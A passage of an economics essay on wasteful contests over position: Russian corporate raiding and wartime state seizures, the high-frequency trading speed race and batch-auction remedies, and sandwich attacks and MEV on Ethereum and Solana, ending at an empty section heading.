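Russians use the word *reiderstvo*, or raiding, for the illegal takeover of a company. For *Corporate Raiding and the Role of the State in Russia*, Rochlitz (2013) collected about 1,500 newspaper articles that show how raiders worked. Raiders needed documents that made their claim to a company look valid. In 2004, Moscow police investigated the owner of Plutos, a meat-processing plant, and made him hand over company documents before they dropped the charges. Six months later, raiders used the documents to take the plant. It changed hands six times in three months, and the last owners sold off the equipment before a court could hear the case.

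A court decision could help raiders even if the court later withdrew it. In 2007 raiders justified their occupation of a cement plant in Angarsk, in Siberia, with search warrants from small courts far away. Several of the courts withdrew their decisions when they discovered the fraud, but the raiders were already inside. Police could also arrest an owner on a minor charge and keep him in prison while raiders took his firm, as happened to the agricultural company Agromol in 2008. Some raids still relied on force. In 2001 police in Yekaterinburg drove an engineering company's guards to a forest 40 kilometres away, and two hours later 70 armed men took over the company.

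Rochlitz found 312 raids between 1999 and 2010 for which two independent sources reported illegal methods. State agencies illegally helped or organised 37% of the raids up to 2002 and 61% from 2003 onwards. In 2003 the authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the owner of the oil company Yukos. They then claimed $27 billion in taxes from Yukos, and its main asset ended up with a state oil company. Russian courts ruled that all this was legal. Rochlitz suspects that lower officials took it as permission to do the same.

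Early raids mostly hit large factories, with an average of 3,000 employees. Big industrial groups commissioned many of these raids to complete their holdings. The tycoon Vladimir Potanin said in 2003 that such groups had become interested in civilised rules once most of them had finished consolidating their assets. From 2005 the victims had about 750 employees on average and were more often shops, builders or service businesses. Many were less than ten years old.

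### Where raids were common

Rochlitz compared 81 regions over twelve years and found that raids were more common where Vladimir Putin's party and the Kremlin's presidential candidate won more votes. An extra ten percentage points in the presidential vote was associated with about 0.14 more raids a year, compared with a regional average of 0.32. He suggests that the Kremlin tolerated predation by regional officials as long as they delivered votes, but he has no direct evidence of such a bargain.

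Raids were rarer where the governor had served longer and where the economy had grown faster during his time in office. This fits Olson's view that a bandit who stays takes less. But raids were not clearly more common under governors from outside the region than under local ones, although the theory implies that they should be. Several of the other results are only weakly significant.

Rochlitz also reports more raids in regions with more electoral fraud, but this result is doubtful. His fraud index gives each region a single score for the whole period, and his regression already allows each region its own average number of raids, so a fixed score should explain nothing more.

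There were probably many more than 312 raids. Rochlitz found more raids where the press was freer, which suggests that newspapers elsewhere missed some. *Violent Corporate Raiding in Russia* (2015) uses 543 cases that a business organisation recorded from 2011 to 2013 alone. Baltic Worlds' *Attention, Muscovites! A pretend remodeling is in progress* cites an estimate of 60,000 raids a year, but Rochlitz found no solid evidence for such figures.

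### Strong enforcement without impartial judges

Suppose a company is worth 100. A raider can hire gunmen for 25, and he keeps the company unless the police throw them out. He can also pay a judge 40 for a false ruling, which is useful only if the police enforce it. The table shows the raider's average profit.

| Situation | Gunmen | False ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Police enforce 30% of court rulings; every judge takes bribes | 45 | −10 |
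| Police enforce 90%; every judge takes bribes | −15 | 50 |
| Police enforce 90%; one judge in five takes bribes, and the others keep the money without helping | −15 | −22 |

Stronger policing makes hiring gunmen unprofitable, but it also makes a corrupt ruling worth more. Russia moved roughly from the first row to the second. Raiding becomes unprofitable only in the third row, where most judges cannot be bought. An official who can tell the judge what to decide profits more than the raider because he doesn't have to pay the 40.

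### Seizures since 2022

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, prosecutors have gone to court to seize companies for the state. The Moscow Times' *Prosecutor General Ousts Official Overseeing Wartime Corporate Asset Seizures* (2026) reports that the government had nationalised private assets worth 6.5 trillion roubles, or about $81 billion, by July 2026. The Moscow Times' *Власти изъяли у собственников и национализировали компании еще на триллион рублей* (2026) gives figures from the Moscow law firm NSP, which counts the cases.

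| Period | Anti-corruption suits heard | Value taken in those suits (roubles) | Value of all seizures (roubles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 13 | 155 billion | – |
| 2025 | 45 | almost 1.2 trillion | 3.1 trillion |
| January–August 2026 | 54 | about 745 billion | 980 billion |

The total for 2026 is about half the total for the same months of 2025, although prosecutors brought more anti-corruption suits. A partner at NSP explained that the state had already taken many of the large companies and prosecutors were now pursuing former officials at every level of wealth. NSP may have missed some cases. The values are also uncertain, because the prosecutor who ran the campaign reportedly inflated them in court filings before his dismissal in July 2026.

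In a typical anti-corruption suit, prosecutors argue that the owner once held public office and used it to enrich his company. In 2024 the Constitutional Court ruled that the ten-year time limit on such claims did not protect the property of officials designated as corrupt. The Straits Times' *Wealthy Russians see empires crumble as Putin seizes assets* (2026) describes the case of Vadim Moshkovich, who founded the agricultural company Rusagro and sat in the upper house of parliament from 2006 to 2014. In May 2026 a court ordered the seizure of his family's 49% stake, and within days an affiliate of a state bank was managing the assets. He denies the accusations. The Moscow Times' *Russia Confiscates $7.6Bln in Assets in Largest Nationalization Yet* (2026) reports that the Interior Ministry valued everything it took from him at 550 billion roubles, apparently the largest seizure so far.

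Some of these owners may have broken the law. But several of the richest Russians have also held public office, and most of the tycoons who lost their companies had weaker ties to the Kremlin than the country's top businessmen. Loyalty did not always protect owners either. Konstantin Strukov, a gold-mining magnate and member of the ruling party, received a state honour from Putin in 2021 and lost his business in 2025. Even members of the elite cannot rely on the law against each other, and North and colleagues consider being able to do so a condition for opening a society further.

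NV's *No one is safe* (2026), summarizing an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*, quotes a researcher's estimate that more than 90% of confiscated assets end up with state corporations or Putin's old friends. Seizures made up 40% of the value of Russian mergers and acquisitions in 2026, up from 7% in 2024. The government also needs money for the war, which gives it the short horizon that Olson associated with confiscation.

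### Ordinary disputes

The legal scholar Kathryn Hendley viewed Russian courts more favourably. She found that powerful people can manipulate a case that interests them, but that "mundane cases are handled in accordance with the prevailing law". The two views are compatible, because a bribe of 40 is worth paying to win a company worth 100 but not to collect an unpaid bill for 10.

Gans-Morse's survey supports her. He asked firms how likely they were, on a scale from 1 to 7, to use various methods if a competitor tried to take their property. Going to the commercial courts scored 5.7, using informal connections in those courts 4.3, and turning to a gang 1.9. *Property Rights in Post-Soviet Russia* reports that 46% of the firms had used the courts in the previous three years. Only about 14% admitted relying on connections there, though others may have preferred not to say.

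What firms did in a crisis is better evidence than what they told interviewers. The number of court cases between firms rose by less than 10% in the financial crisis of 1998, when customers stopped paying, but by nearly 80% in the crisis of 2009. Firms are unlikely to have brought so many claims for debt if they expected the courts to be useless.

This evidence ends in 2010, before the recent seizures. It also concerns disputes between firms, whereas the state is the plaintiff in an anti-corruption suit. Predictable courts for small claims may not reassure someone deciding whether to build a large company. Rochlitz notes that the entry rate of new firms in Russia had been falling for about fifteen years when he wrote, though he could not establish that raiding was the cause.

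## The race for speed in stock trading

A stock exchange applies its rules far more impartially than a Russian court does. Its computer handles orders in the sequence they arrive, no matter who sent them, and every accepted offer becomes a binding trade. Even so, trading firms have spent heavily to get their orders in a few millionths of a second before their rivals. Economists call this kind of contest over rank a positional contest.

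### How a microsecond wins the whole prize

Most exchanges trade continuously. Anyone can post an offer to buy or sell shares at a stated price, and when a matching order arrives, the trade happens at once. Firms called market makers post offers to both buy and sell all day. They earn the spread, the gap between the price they buy at and the slightly higher price they sell at. Investors pay the spread in exchange for trading immediately.

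An offer becomes stale when news changes what a share is worth before the market maker has changed her price. Suppose she offers to sell shares at $100.01, and news makes them worth $100.10. Anyone who buys before she cancels makes 9 cents a share. If she and five other firms see the news at the same instant and are equally fast, each has a one in six chance of reaching the exchange first. She loses the 9 cents five times out of six, or 7.5 cents a share on average. These trades are within the exchange's rules, which hold her to her offer until she cancels it.

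Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage, latency being the engineers' word for delay. The first firm to arrive can take every share on offer, leaving nothing for a firm that arrives a microsecond (a millionth of a second) later, so each firm has a reason to pay for even a tiny gain in speed. The market maker does too, because she needs speed to cancel her offer in time. She passes her losses on to ordinary investors. If 30 of them trade with her between one piece of news and the next, she must charge each of them another quarter of a cent a share to break even.

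### Chicago and New York

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied two investments that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One is a futures contract that trades in Chicago, and the other is a fund that trades on exchanges around New York. Their prices move together almost perfectly over a minute or more, but in 2011 they had almost no correlation over a millisecond (a thousandth of a second), because news of a price change takes time to travel. In the meantime, a fast firm can buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other.

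The median gap between the two prices lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds by 2011. But the median profit from a gap stayed at about 0.08 index points, or $4 on one futures contract.

Competition usually reduces profits. When bakers do well, more people open bakeries and the price of bread falls. In the speed race, the profit from each price gap depends on how far the price jumped, not on how fast firms react. As firms got faster, they closed each gap sooner, but the winner still earned the full gap. The number of gaps rose and fell with the market's volatility. Budish and colleagues estimated that this one pair of investments was worth about $75 million a year to the winning firms.

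In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut the round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links then cut it to less than 9, so the cable was no longer fast enough to win. A firm that paid for the cable gained an advantage only over firms that had not, and that advantage disappeared once every serious competitor had it.

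### What the London messages show

Ordinary trading records list the winner of a race but not the losers, so researchers had trouble telling a race from any other trade. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) used the messages that firms exchange with the stock exchange's computers, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. Britain's financial regulator requested about 2.2 billion of these messages from the London Stock Exchange, covering the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days between August and October 2015.

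Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same stock at the same price, at least one succeeded, and at least one failed. The second message also had to arrive too soon after the first to be a reaction to it, usually within about 200 microseconds.

The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest firms, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, though the average margin was 79. A stock's races took up 0.043 seconds of the day in total, but 22% of the value traded changed hands in them. Some races were so close that small random delays inside the exchange decided them, and in about 4% of races the winning message had arrived after the first losing one.

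The average race was worth only about £2. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both the wins and the losses. Race profits came to 0.0042% of the value of all trades, or 42p on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that without the races, investors would pay 17% less to trade immediately. They put total race profits at about £60 million a year in Britain and about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

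The global figure is a rough extrapolation. It applies results from one exchange over nine weeks to countries whose markets work differently, and it leaves out bonds, currencies and futures. The London results also depend on how close together in time two messages must be to count as a race.

| Longest time allowed between messages | Races per FTSE 100 stock a day | Share of all trading | Saving on the cost of trading if races ended |
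|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 7% |
| Main definition (about 200 on average) | 537 | 21% | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 42% |

A longer window counts slower firms that were racing, but it may also count traders who were reacting to something else. The global prize is $2.3 billion under the narrowest definition in the table and $8.4 billion under the widest.

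### How much of the prize the rivals spend

The prize is the most the firms could win, and how much of it they waste depends on how much they spend competing for it. In 1980 Gordon Tullock modelled this kind of contest as a lottery in which each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending.

Suppose the prize is *V*, one firm spends *x*, and its rivals together spend *S*. The firm's expected profit is *Vx*/(*x* + *S*) − *x*. One more dollar of spending adds *VS*/(*x* + *S*)² to its expected winnings, so the firm spends more until this gain falls to one dollar. With *n* identical firms, *S* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and each firm spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², for a total of *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*. The table shows the result for a prize of 100.

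| Number of rivals | Each spends | All spend | Each expects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 6 | 13.9 | 83 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

Six equal firms competing for $5 billion would together spend about $4.2 billion. As the number of firms grows, the total approaches the full $5 billion, which matches Posner's result that rivals for a monopoly spend its full value to get it. Real trading firms are not equal, so this shows only how large the waste could be.

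A speed race may also reward a small lead more than a lottery does. If a firm that outspends its only rival by two to one gets odds of four to one instead of two to one, the two firms together will spend as much as the prize is worth. Cheaper technology doesn't reduce spending in the model, because if the cost of a given gain in speed halves, each firm buys twice as much speed.

### Auctions every tenth of a second

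Budish and colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions so that exchanges would stop rewarding such small differences in speed. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them at a single price where supply meets demand. It keeps the orders secret until then and ignores the sequence in which they arrived.

The market maker in the earlier example then has until the end of the interval to cancel. A firm that is a tenth of a millisecond faster can trade against her outdated offer only if the news arrives in the last tenth of a millisecond, which is one thousandth of the interval. Even then, if several firms have seen the news, they must outbid each other for her shares. This pushes the price towards $100.10, so she gets back most of the 9 cents.

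The main drawback of batch auctions is delay. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, objects that no one can trade between auctions, so other traders have no new price to learn from. Haas and Zoican (2016), in *Discrete or continuous trading?*, add that an auction may come before market makers have processed the news, so their offers are stale anyway. In their model, batch auctions can make trading more expensive unless they are very frequent or very infrequent.

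The best evidence comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which held a batch auction about every five seconds until it moved to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. The exchange explained in The Taiwan Monthly that other major markets already traded continuously and that it expected the change to increase efficiency and transparency.

Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared 100 of Taiwan's largest stocks with similar stocks in South Korea, which faced the same pandemic. The losses that market makers suffer when prices move against them just after a trade rose by 36%, as the theory of sniping predicts. The rest of the spread, which covers market makers' other costs and their profits, fell by 11%. Overall, investors paid about 5% more to trade. In the least traded of these stocks, the two effects cancelled out. Prices reflected information better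 by some measures and worse by others.

Other researchers viewed the switch more favourably. Aldridge, Lee, Riccò and Wang found that shares in small and medium-sized companies became cheaper or easier to trade and that their prices became more efficient. But faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports that the number of shares on offer more than doubled and that spreads fell. Citadel Securities is one of the world's largest high-speed trading firms, so it has a stake in the answer.

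Five seconds is fifty times the interval Budish and colleagues suggested, and it may have been too long for smaller companies. The exchange had already shortened the interval from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014, and *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that the market worked better afterwards. The Taiwanese evidence supports the claim that continuous trading encourages sniping, but it cannot show whether auctions every tenth of a second would be better overall.

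### Speed bumps and the interests of exchanges

Some exchanges have adopted a milder remedy, a short delay known as a speed bump. The American exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds. The delay also applies to cancellations, so it does not give market makers a head start over snipers. It protects orders that IEX's own computer reprices when prices change elsewhere, because the computer can reprice them while a sniper's order is still waiting.

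Other speed bumps delay only the orders that would take up an existing offer. In 2015 Toronto's Alpha exchange introduced a delay of this kind, lasting one to three milliseconds. In *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017), Chen, Foley and colleagues found that it helped market makers on Alpha but raised trading costs across the Canadian market, as one would expect if part of the sniping moved elsewhere. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites a model by Brolley and Cimon in which a delay on one exchange concentrates informed traders on its faster competitor. In 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let the exchange Cboe EDGA impose such a delay, because Cboe had not shown that it was fair to the traders it would slow down.

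In Europe, several exchanges hold frequent auctions alongside continuous trading. Aldridge's *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) notes that these auctions gained business between 2022 and 2025 while continuous trading declined. But the EU's markets regulator found in 2019 that 99.9% of the orders in these auctions took their price from another market. Auctions like these depend on a continuous market for their prices, so they cannot replace it.

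Exchanges have good reason to keep the race going because they get a share of what the racers spend. Trading volume in Taiwan rose after the switch, and Indriawan and colleagues think sniping is the likely cause. An exchange that charges for each trade would lose money by stopping sniping. a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, which summarises a talk by Budish, says that exchanges earn their money from data and speed rather than trading fees. For example, they rent out space beside their computers, and a firm that no longer needed to be first would pay less for it.

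Budish, Lee and Shim argue that competition between exchanges may not solve the problem. The first exchange to adopt batch auctions could attract investors from its rivals, but if the rivals copied it, all the exchanges would lose the income from selling speed, so they are better off if none of them starts. Olson's point about lobbies also applies, since each investor loses only pennies on a trade while six firms win most of the races.

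### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that contests over rank become more important as countries get richer. Growth can eventually give every household a washing machine, but it can't give everyone a secluded house by the sea or a job at the top of a company. Hirsch called such houses and jobs positional goods. He compared the people competing for them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better.

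Education was one of his main examples. If employers give the best jobs to the people with the most qualifications, the value of a degree depends on how many other people have one. If everyone studied for another year, they would all keep the same place in the queue for those jobs. Unlike a microsecond saved in trading, the extra year may also teach people something useful.

Robert Frank, another economist, used the term positional externality for the harm that one person's spending does to other people's relative position. In a 2005 article, he described a choice between two worlds. In one, you have a house of 4,000 square feet and everyone else has 6,000. In the other, you have 3,000 and everyone else has 2,000. Most people choose the second world, where their house is smaller but bigger than their neighbours'. But if they can have either four weeks of holiday while others get six, or two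 weeks while others get one, most people choose the four weeks.

Frank concluded that people care more about rank in housing than in leisure, so they work too much and spend too much on houses. But a bigger house may also give its buyers access to the best school. The answers also concern imaginary choices, so they are weak evidence of how much money people waste in practice.

### Limits, taxes and smaller prizes

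Everybody in such a contest would be better off if they all spent less, so they may agree on a limit. In the example with ten rivals and a prize of 100, each spends 9 and expects to keep 1. If they agree to spend only 3 each, everyone still has a one in ten chance of winning but expects to keep 7. But a firm that secretly raised its spending to 25 would have almost an even chance of winning and would expect to keep 23. The agreement will collapse unless someone can inspect the accounts and punish cheats.

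Formula One introduced a limit of this type in 2021, when it capped most of each racing team's spending at a base figure of $145 million for the year. Red Bull, whose driver won that season's championship, exceeded its limit by 1.6%. The sport's governing body fined the team $7 million and reduced its permitted aerodynamic testing.

A tax needs less agreement among the rivals. If the government charges a dollar for every dollar spent on the race, each of the ten firms cuts its spending from 9 to 4.5 and pays 4.5 in tax. The firms are no worse off, and the public gets 45 that the firms would otherwise have wasted. Frank favoured a tax on consumption with higher rates for people who spend more. Either tax requires the government to recognise wasteful spending, but a faster computer may help a firm manage its risks as well as win races.

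Batch auctions instead make the prize smaller. In Tullock's model, spending falls in proportion to the prize, so a rule that removes 90% of the prize also removes 90% of the waste, without anyone having to inspect the firms' budgets. This is possible in stock trading because an exchange's rules create the prize, whereas changing the rules cannot create more seaside land. The same approach may work for other races that depend on the order in which a system handles requests, such as those to get transactions onto a blockchain first.

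### When a race is useful

Competition between trading firms has benefited outsiders by helping computers make trading much cheaper than it was when people shouted orders across a floor. But Aquilina and colleagues point out that most of the fall in costs seems to have come by the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds.

Evidence on later gains in speed is mixed. Indriawan and colleagues cite a study by Shkilko and Sokolov, who found that investors' trading costs fell by 2.6% when bad weather disrupted some of the fastest trading strategies in the United States. They also cite a 2% fall in Sweden when market makers could buy a faster connection, and a 10% fall after a Japanese exchange upgraded its system. Speed can help other firms trade against a market maker's outdated prices, but it can also help her keep those prices up to date, so not every investment in speed is waste.

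A limit on competition can also protect the firms already in a market. In 1972 Lee Benham compared American states that restricted advertising for spectacles with states that did not, and found that people paid considerably more in the states with restrictions. Advertisements had helped buyers find cheaper opticians, as well as drawing customers from one optician to another.

Job applications show what can happen when competing suddenly takes much less effort. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short-term work, and measured how closely each one fitted the advertised job. Before AI language models, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications. Writing one took effort, and the people who made the effort tended to be better workers. Once AI could write a tailored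 application in seconds, employers could no longer learn much about an applicant from it, and they stopped paying more for it.

Galdin and Silbert then used a model of this market to estimate what happens when written applications carry no information about ability. In their simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before AI and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures describe one website on which employers had relied on written applications. Writing applications used up applicants' time, and much of that time went into taking jobs from each other. But the writing also helped employers choose, as the danger of a duel may have helped patrons choose.

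## Ethereum and Solana: profit from reordering other people's trades

Ethereum is a public network on which people trade digital tokens. Unlike a stock exchange, it has no first-come, first-served rule. Whoever assembles the next batch of transactions chooses their order and can sell the best positions to the highest bidder. Researchers call the profit from choosing and ordering transactions maximal extractable value (MEV). Some of this profit is payment for useful work, while the rest comes at other traders' expense.

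### How a sandwich attack works

A blockchain is a record of transactions copied across the many computers that run its network. The network adds transactions in batches called blocks, about one every 12 seconds on Ethereum. Ethereum randomly picks a validator to add each block. Validators are computers whose owners have deposited at least 32 ETH, Ethereum's currency. A new transaction normally waits for its block in a public queue, where anyone can read it.

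Many trades go through an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of two tokens and sets the price from the amounts in it. In the simplest design, the product of the two amounts must stay the same. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, a token worth one dollar. A user pays in 100,000 USDC, which raises the pool's USDC to 2,100,000. Its ETH must then fall to 952.38, so the user gets 47.62 ETH. The price was 2,000 USDC per ETH when she started, but she pays an average of 2,100 because a purchase this large pushes the price up.

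An attacker who sees her order in the queue can carry out a sandwich attack by buying just before her and selling just after. The table ignores fees.

| Step | USDC in the pool | ETH in the pool | What the trader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000,000 | 1,000 | – |
| Attacker spends 50,000 USDC | 2,050,000 | 975.61 | 24.39 ETH |
| User spends 100,000 USDC | 2,150,000 | 930.23 | 45.38 ETH |
| Attacker sells 24.39 ETH | about 2,095,070 | 954.62 | about 54,930 USDC |

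The attacker gains about 4,930 USDC. The user gets 2.24 ETH less than she would have without the attack, a loss of about $4,480 if ETH still costs $2,000 elsewhere.

She can protect herself by setting a minimum amount of ETH that she will accept. If the minimum is 99% of the 47.62 ETH, the attacker can spend only about 10,300 USDC before her trade fails, and he gains about 1,050. But with such a tight minimum, her trade may also fail when the price moves for reasons unrelated to an attack. Without a minimum, larger attacks earn more. One of 100,000 USDC would gain about 9,500. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule that the best attack is half the size of the user's trade. The approximation it uses cannot be right for a pool without fees, because it implies that someone who buys and immediately sells back loses money, when he would break even.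 The paper also describes a real attack in March 2025, in which a trader on Ethereum paid 220,000 USDC for another dollar token and received about 5,000.

### Arbitrage and liquidations

Without the attack, the user's purchase would have left the pool's price at 2,205 USDC. Someone could then have bought 47.62 ETH elsewhere for about 95,240 USDC and sold it to the pool for 100,000. This arbitrage would have returned the pool's price to 2,000 for the next customer. It would have cost the user nothing, since she had already overpaid. The attacker's sale also does a small part of this arbitrage, which is why he gains about $450 more than the user loses.

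Liquidations can also be useful. Lending programs let people borrow against their tokens, and if the tokens lose too much value, anyone may repay the loan and take the tokens at a discount. Without liquidations, lenders would risk not being repaid.

Kaihua Qin, Liyi Zhou and Arthur Gervais estimated that between December 2018 and August 2021, bots on Ethereum made $277 million from arbitrage, $174 million from sandwich attacks and $89 million from liquidations. MEV totals therefore combine very different activities.

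### From bidding wars to builders

Until 2022, people called miners used computers to put Ethereum's blocks together. *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), by Philip Daian and colleagues, described how bots competed for good positions in a block by repeatedly raising the fees they offered miners. Losing bids still took up space in blocks and cost money, so the contest made the network more expensive for everyone. The paper also warned that a large enough prize could tempt miners to rewrite recent blocks to take it.

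Flashbots, a research company founded in 2020, offered an alternative. Bots sent sealed bids to miners through a private channel, and a losing bid cost nothing. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) reports, in its review of earlier research, that nearly all the major miners joined and their revenue rose considerably. The auction reduced waste because a bid transfers money to the miner, whereas stock traders use up real resources when they build faster cables. But it also made sandwiching safer for attackers, who could submit both of their trades and the victim's as a single package that went through together or not at all.

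In 2022 Ethereum replaced miners with validators, and Flashbots introduced MEV-Boost, software that separates building a block from proposing it. Specialists called builders assemble blocks and bid to have them chosen. A go-between called a relay shows the validator only the bid and a header, which summarises the block. The validator signs the header of the highest bid before it sees the contents, so it cannot steal the builder's trades. A small validator can then earn about as much from a block as a large one that employs its own MEV experts.

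The arrangement gives builders a reason to sandwich trades. *Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a block has room for three transactions. Four are waiting, with fees of 30, 20, 15 and 5, and an attack on the one paying 5 would earn 50. An honest builder takes the first three and collects 65. A builder willing to attack includes the attack, its victim and the transaction that pays 30, for a total of 85. The attacker can therefore outbid the honest builder, and the validator accepts the higher bid without knowing why it is higher.

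Block building has become highly concentrated. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that three builders produced nearly 80% of Ethereum's blocks between late 2023 and early 2024. A builder that often wins attracts more private orders, since users want their trades to get into a block quickly, and those orders help it win again.

### Private channels

Users can avoid the public queue by sending their trades privately to builders. Mancino and Rezzoli followed 36,205 users after their first sandwich attack in late 2024 or early 2025. Within 60 days, 37% had used a private channel for the first time, and the share was 54% among those attacked seven times. Some would probably have switched anyway, because the private share of all Ethereum transactions rose from 32% to 50% between November 2024 and February 2025.

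In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) tested how well such protection works by searching six networks for sandwich attacks on supposedly protected trades made between July 2023 and June 2026. They found that attackers had made about $346 million after fees.

| Network | Intended protection | Attacks | Attackers' net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | Trades go only to the next few validators | 28.0 million | $345.2 million |
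| Tron | Validators take trades in order of arrival | 38,567 | $643,000 |
| Ethereum | Users can send trades privately | 30,607 | $255,000 |
| Base | One operator orders trades from a hidden queue | 1,889 | $2,400 |
| Arbitrum | One operator orders trades from a hidden queue | 0 | – |
| Monad | Trades go only to the next few validators | 0 | – |

These rows are not fully comparable. The table leaves out attacks on trades in Ethereum's public queue, which are far more common than the attacks it counts. Solana has no permanent public queue, so every trade there counts as protected, although its designers left the queue out more for speed than for secrecy. Heimbach and colleagues also counted only bots with at least 100 attacks, most of them profitable, so occasional attacks may have occurred where the table shows zero. Monad had been running for only seven months. Heimbach works for Category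 Labs, which develops Monad's software, but the team published its code so that others can check the result.

On Ethereum, the weak point seems to be services that show private trades to arbitrageurs, who bid to trade immediately after the user. The user gets part of the winning bid. Two of these services, MEV-Share and MEVBlocker, hide different information about a trade, so a bot that watches both can match their records and learn more than either reveals alone. Another service, Blink, shows everything to traders it has approved. It relies on them wanting to keep their access, much as a limited-access order relies on privileges that its members would lose by fighting.

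From August 2025, Blink's data included 86% of the victims whom Heimbach and colleagues could trace to any of these services. This does not prove that an approved trader carried out the attacks, since the trades may have leaked elsewhere too. Seven bots made all the Ethereum attacks in the table, and similarities in their code suggest that one operator controlled them. In 62% of the cases tested, nobody could have profited from arbitrage after the victim's trade, so showing the trade to arbitrageurs exposed the user to attack with no prospect of payment.

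Other networks had different weaknesses. On Tron, attackers appear to have won races to reach the validator before their victims, although the network's founder had said that its first-come, first-served rule blocks about 98% of such attempts. On Base, a software fault exposed waiting trades in August 2023. In 2025 a bot there attacked three accounts without needing to see their orders. The accounts were making similar purchases about every two minutes, and the bot guessed when the next one would come.

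### Solana's crackdowns

In March 2024, Jito, a company that supplies software to Solana's validators, closed a public queue it had run for some of them, because of the harm to users. Organisations that help validators qualify for rewards then cut off validators they suspected of helping attackers. Heimbach and colleagues measured sandwiching after each step.

| Period begins with | Attacks a day | Attacks spread over several blocks | Attacks in blocks of validators with unusually many |
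|---|---|---|---|
| Start of data, July 2023 | 9,000 | 39% | 50% |
| Jito closes its queue, March 2024 | 28,000 | 13% | 7% |
| Solana Foundation removes validators, June 2024 | 46,000 | 15% | 16% |
| Marinade blocks validators, February 2025 | 26,000 | 79% | 9% |
| Jito's fund removes validators, October 2025 | 20,000 | 96% | 2% |

Attacks fell after the last two steps, but they were still more common than the average for the first period. Within that first period, they had peaked at 125,000 a day just before Jito closed its queue. The crackdowns led attackers to stop depending on particular validators and to spread their trades over several blocks, where a competing trade is more likely to interfere.

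By 2025 the victims were concentrated among users of a few trading applications. The application Axiom accounted for 41% of victims in the second quarter, many times its share of trading. Its users often buy obscure tokens from small pools, which are easy to manipulate, so the high share does not show that Axiom leaked their orders. Almost all of the Axiom trades that attackers hit carried a marker meant to stop Jito from letting other trades go ahead of them. But the marker works only within packages sent through Jito, and only about a sixth of the attacks on these trades showed signs of using such packages.

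### How much attackers earn

On Ethereum, sandwich attackers now keep very little. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* (2026), by an analyst who writes as DataAlways, examined a popular dashboard that showed them making $4.7 million in profit over 30 days in the spring of 2026. Three attacks made up about 99% of this. In one of them, a user spent $1.44 and the dashboard reported a loss of $1.79 million. The token charged a 90% fee on every trade, which caused the dashboard to credit the attacker with a large sum in tokens that he did not have.

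Without the three errors, attackers made about $50,000 in the month, or less than a dollar per attack, after paying $1.4 million in fees. The network destroys part of these fees, and part goes to builders and validators. Before fees, attackers therefore made about $1.45 million. Qin and colleagues' earlier estimate works out at more than $5 million a month. The methods differ, but sandwiching has almost certainly become less profitable, and one likely reason is that 95% of trading by value now goes through private channels.

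Users still lost about $1.3 million that month. Low profits for attackers do not mean that users are safe, because competition passes most of the money on to others. Heimbach and colleagues saw this in blocks that validators publish too late for the network to accept, which reveal the private trades inside them. When those trades also reached the public queue, attackers paid 76% of their takings in fees, and their median profit was one cent. When only bots that watch rejected blocks could see the trades, attackers paid 11% and their median profit was $37. On Solana, attackers paid 10% in fees.

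Researchers also disagree about what counts as an attack. Mancino and Rezzoli found 2,932 attacks on private trades on Ethereum in the last two months of 2024. Heimbach and colleagues found far fewer, partly because gaps in an archive of the public queue had made some public trades look private.

Gogol and colleagues studied five networks that process trades on behalf of Ethereum, including Base and Arbitrum, between January and September 2025. They concluded that more than 95% of apparent sandwiches were false alarms, and that the typical one lost money. They estimated that an attacker who cannot see the queue has a 5% to 20% chance of getting both trades into the right places. They looked only within single blocks, so they would have missed the bot on Base that tried to predict its victims' next purchases. That bot earned only about $200 in total, so missing it would hardly affect their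 conclusion.

### The Peraire-Bueno case

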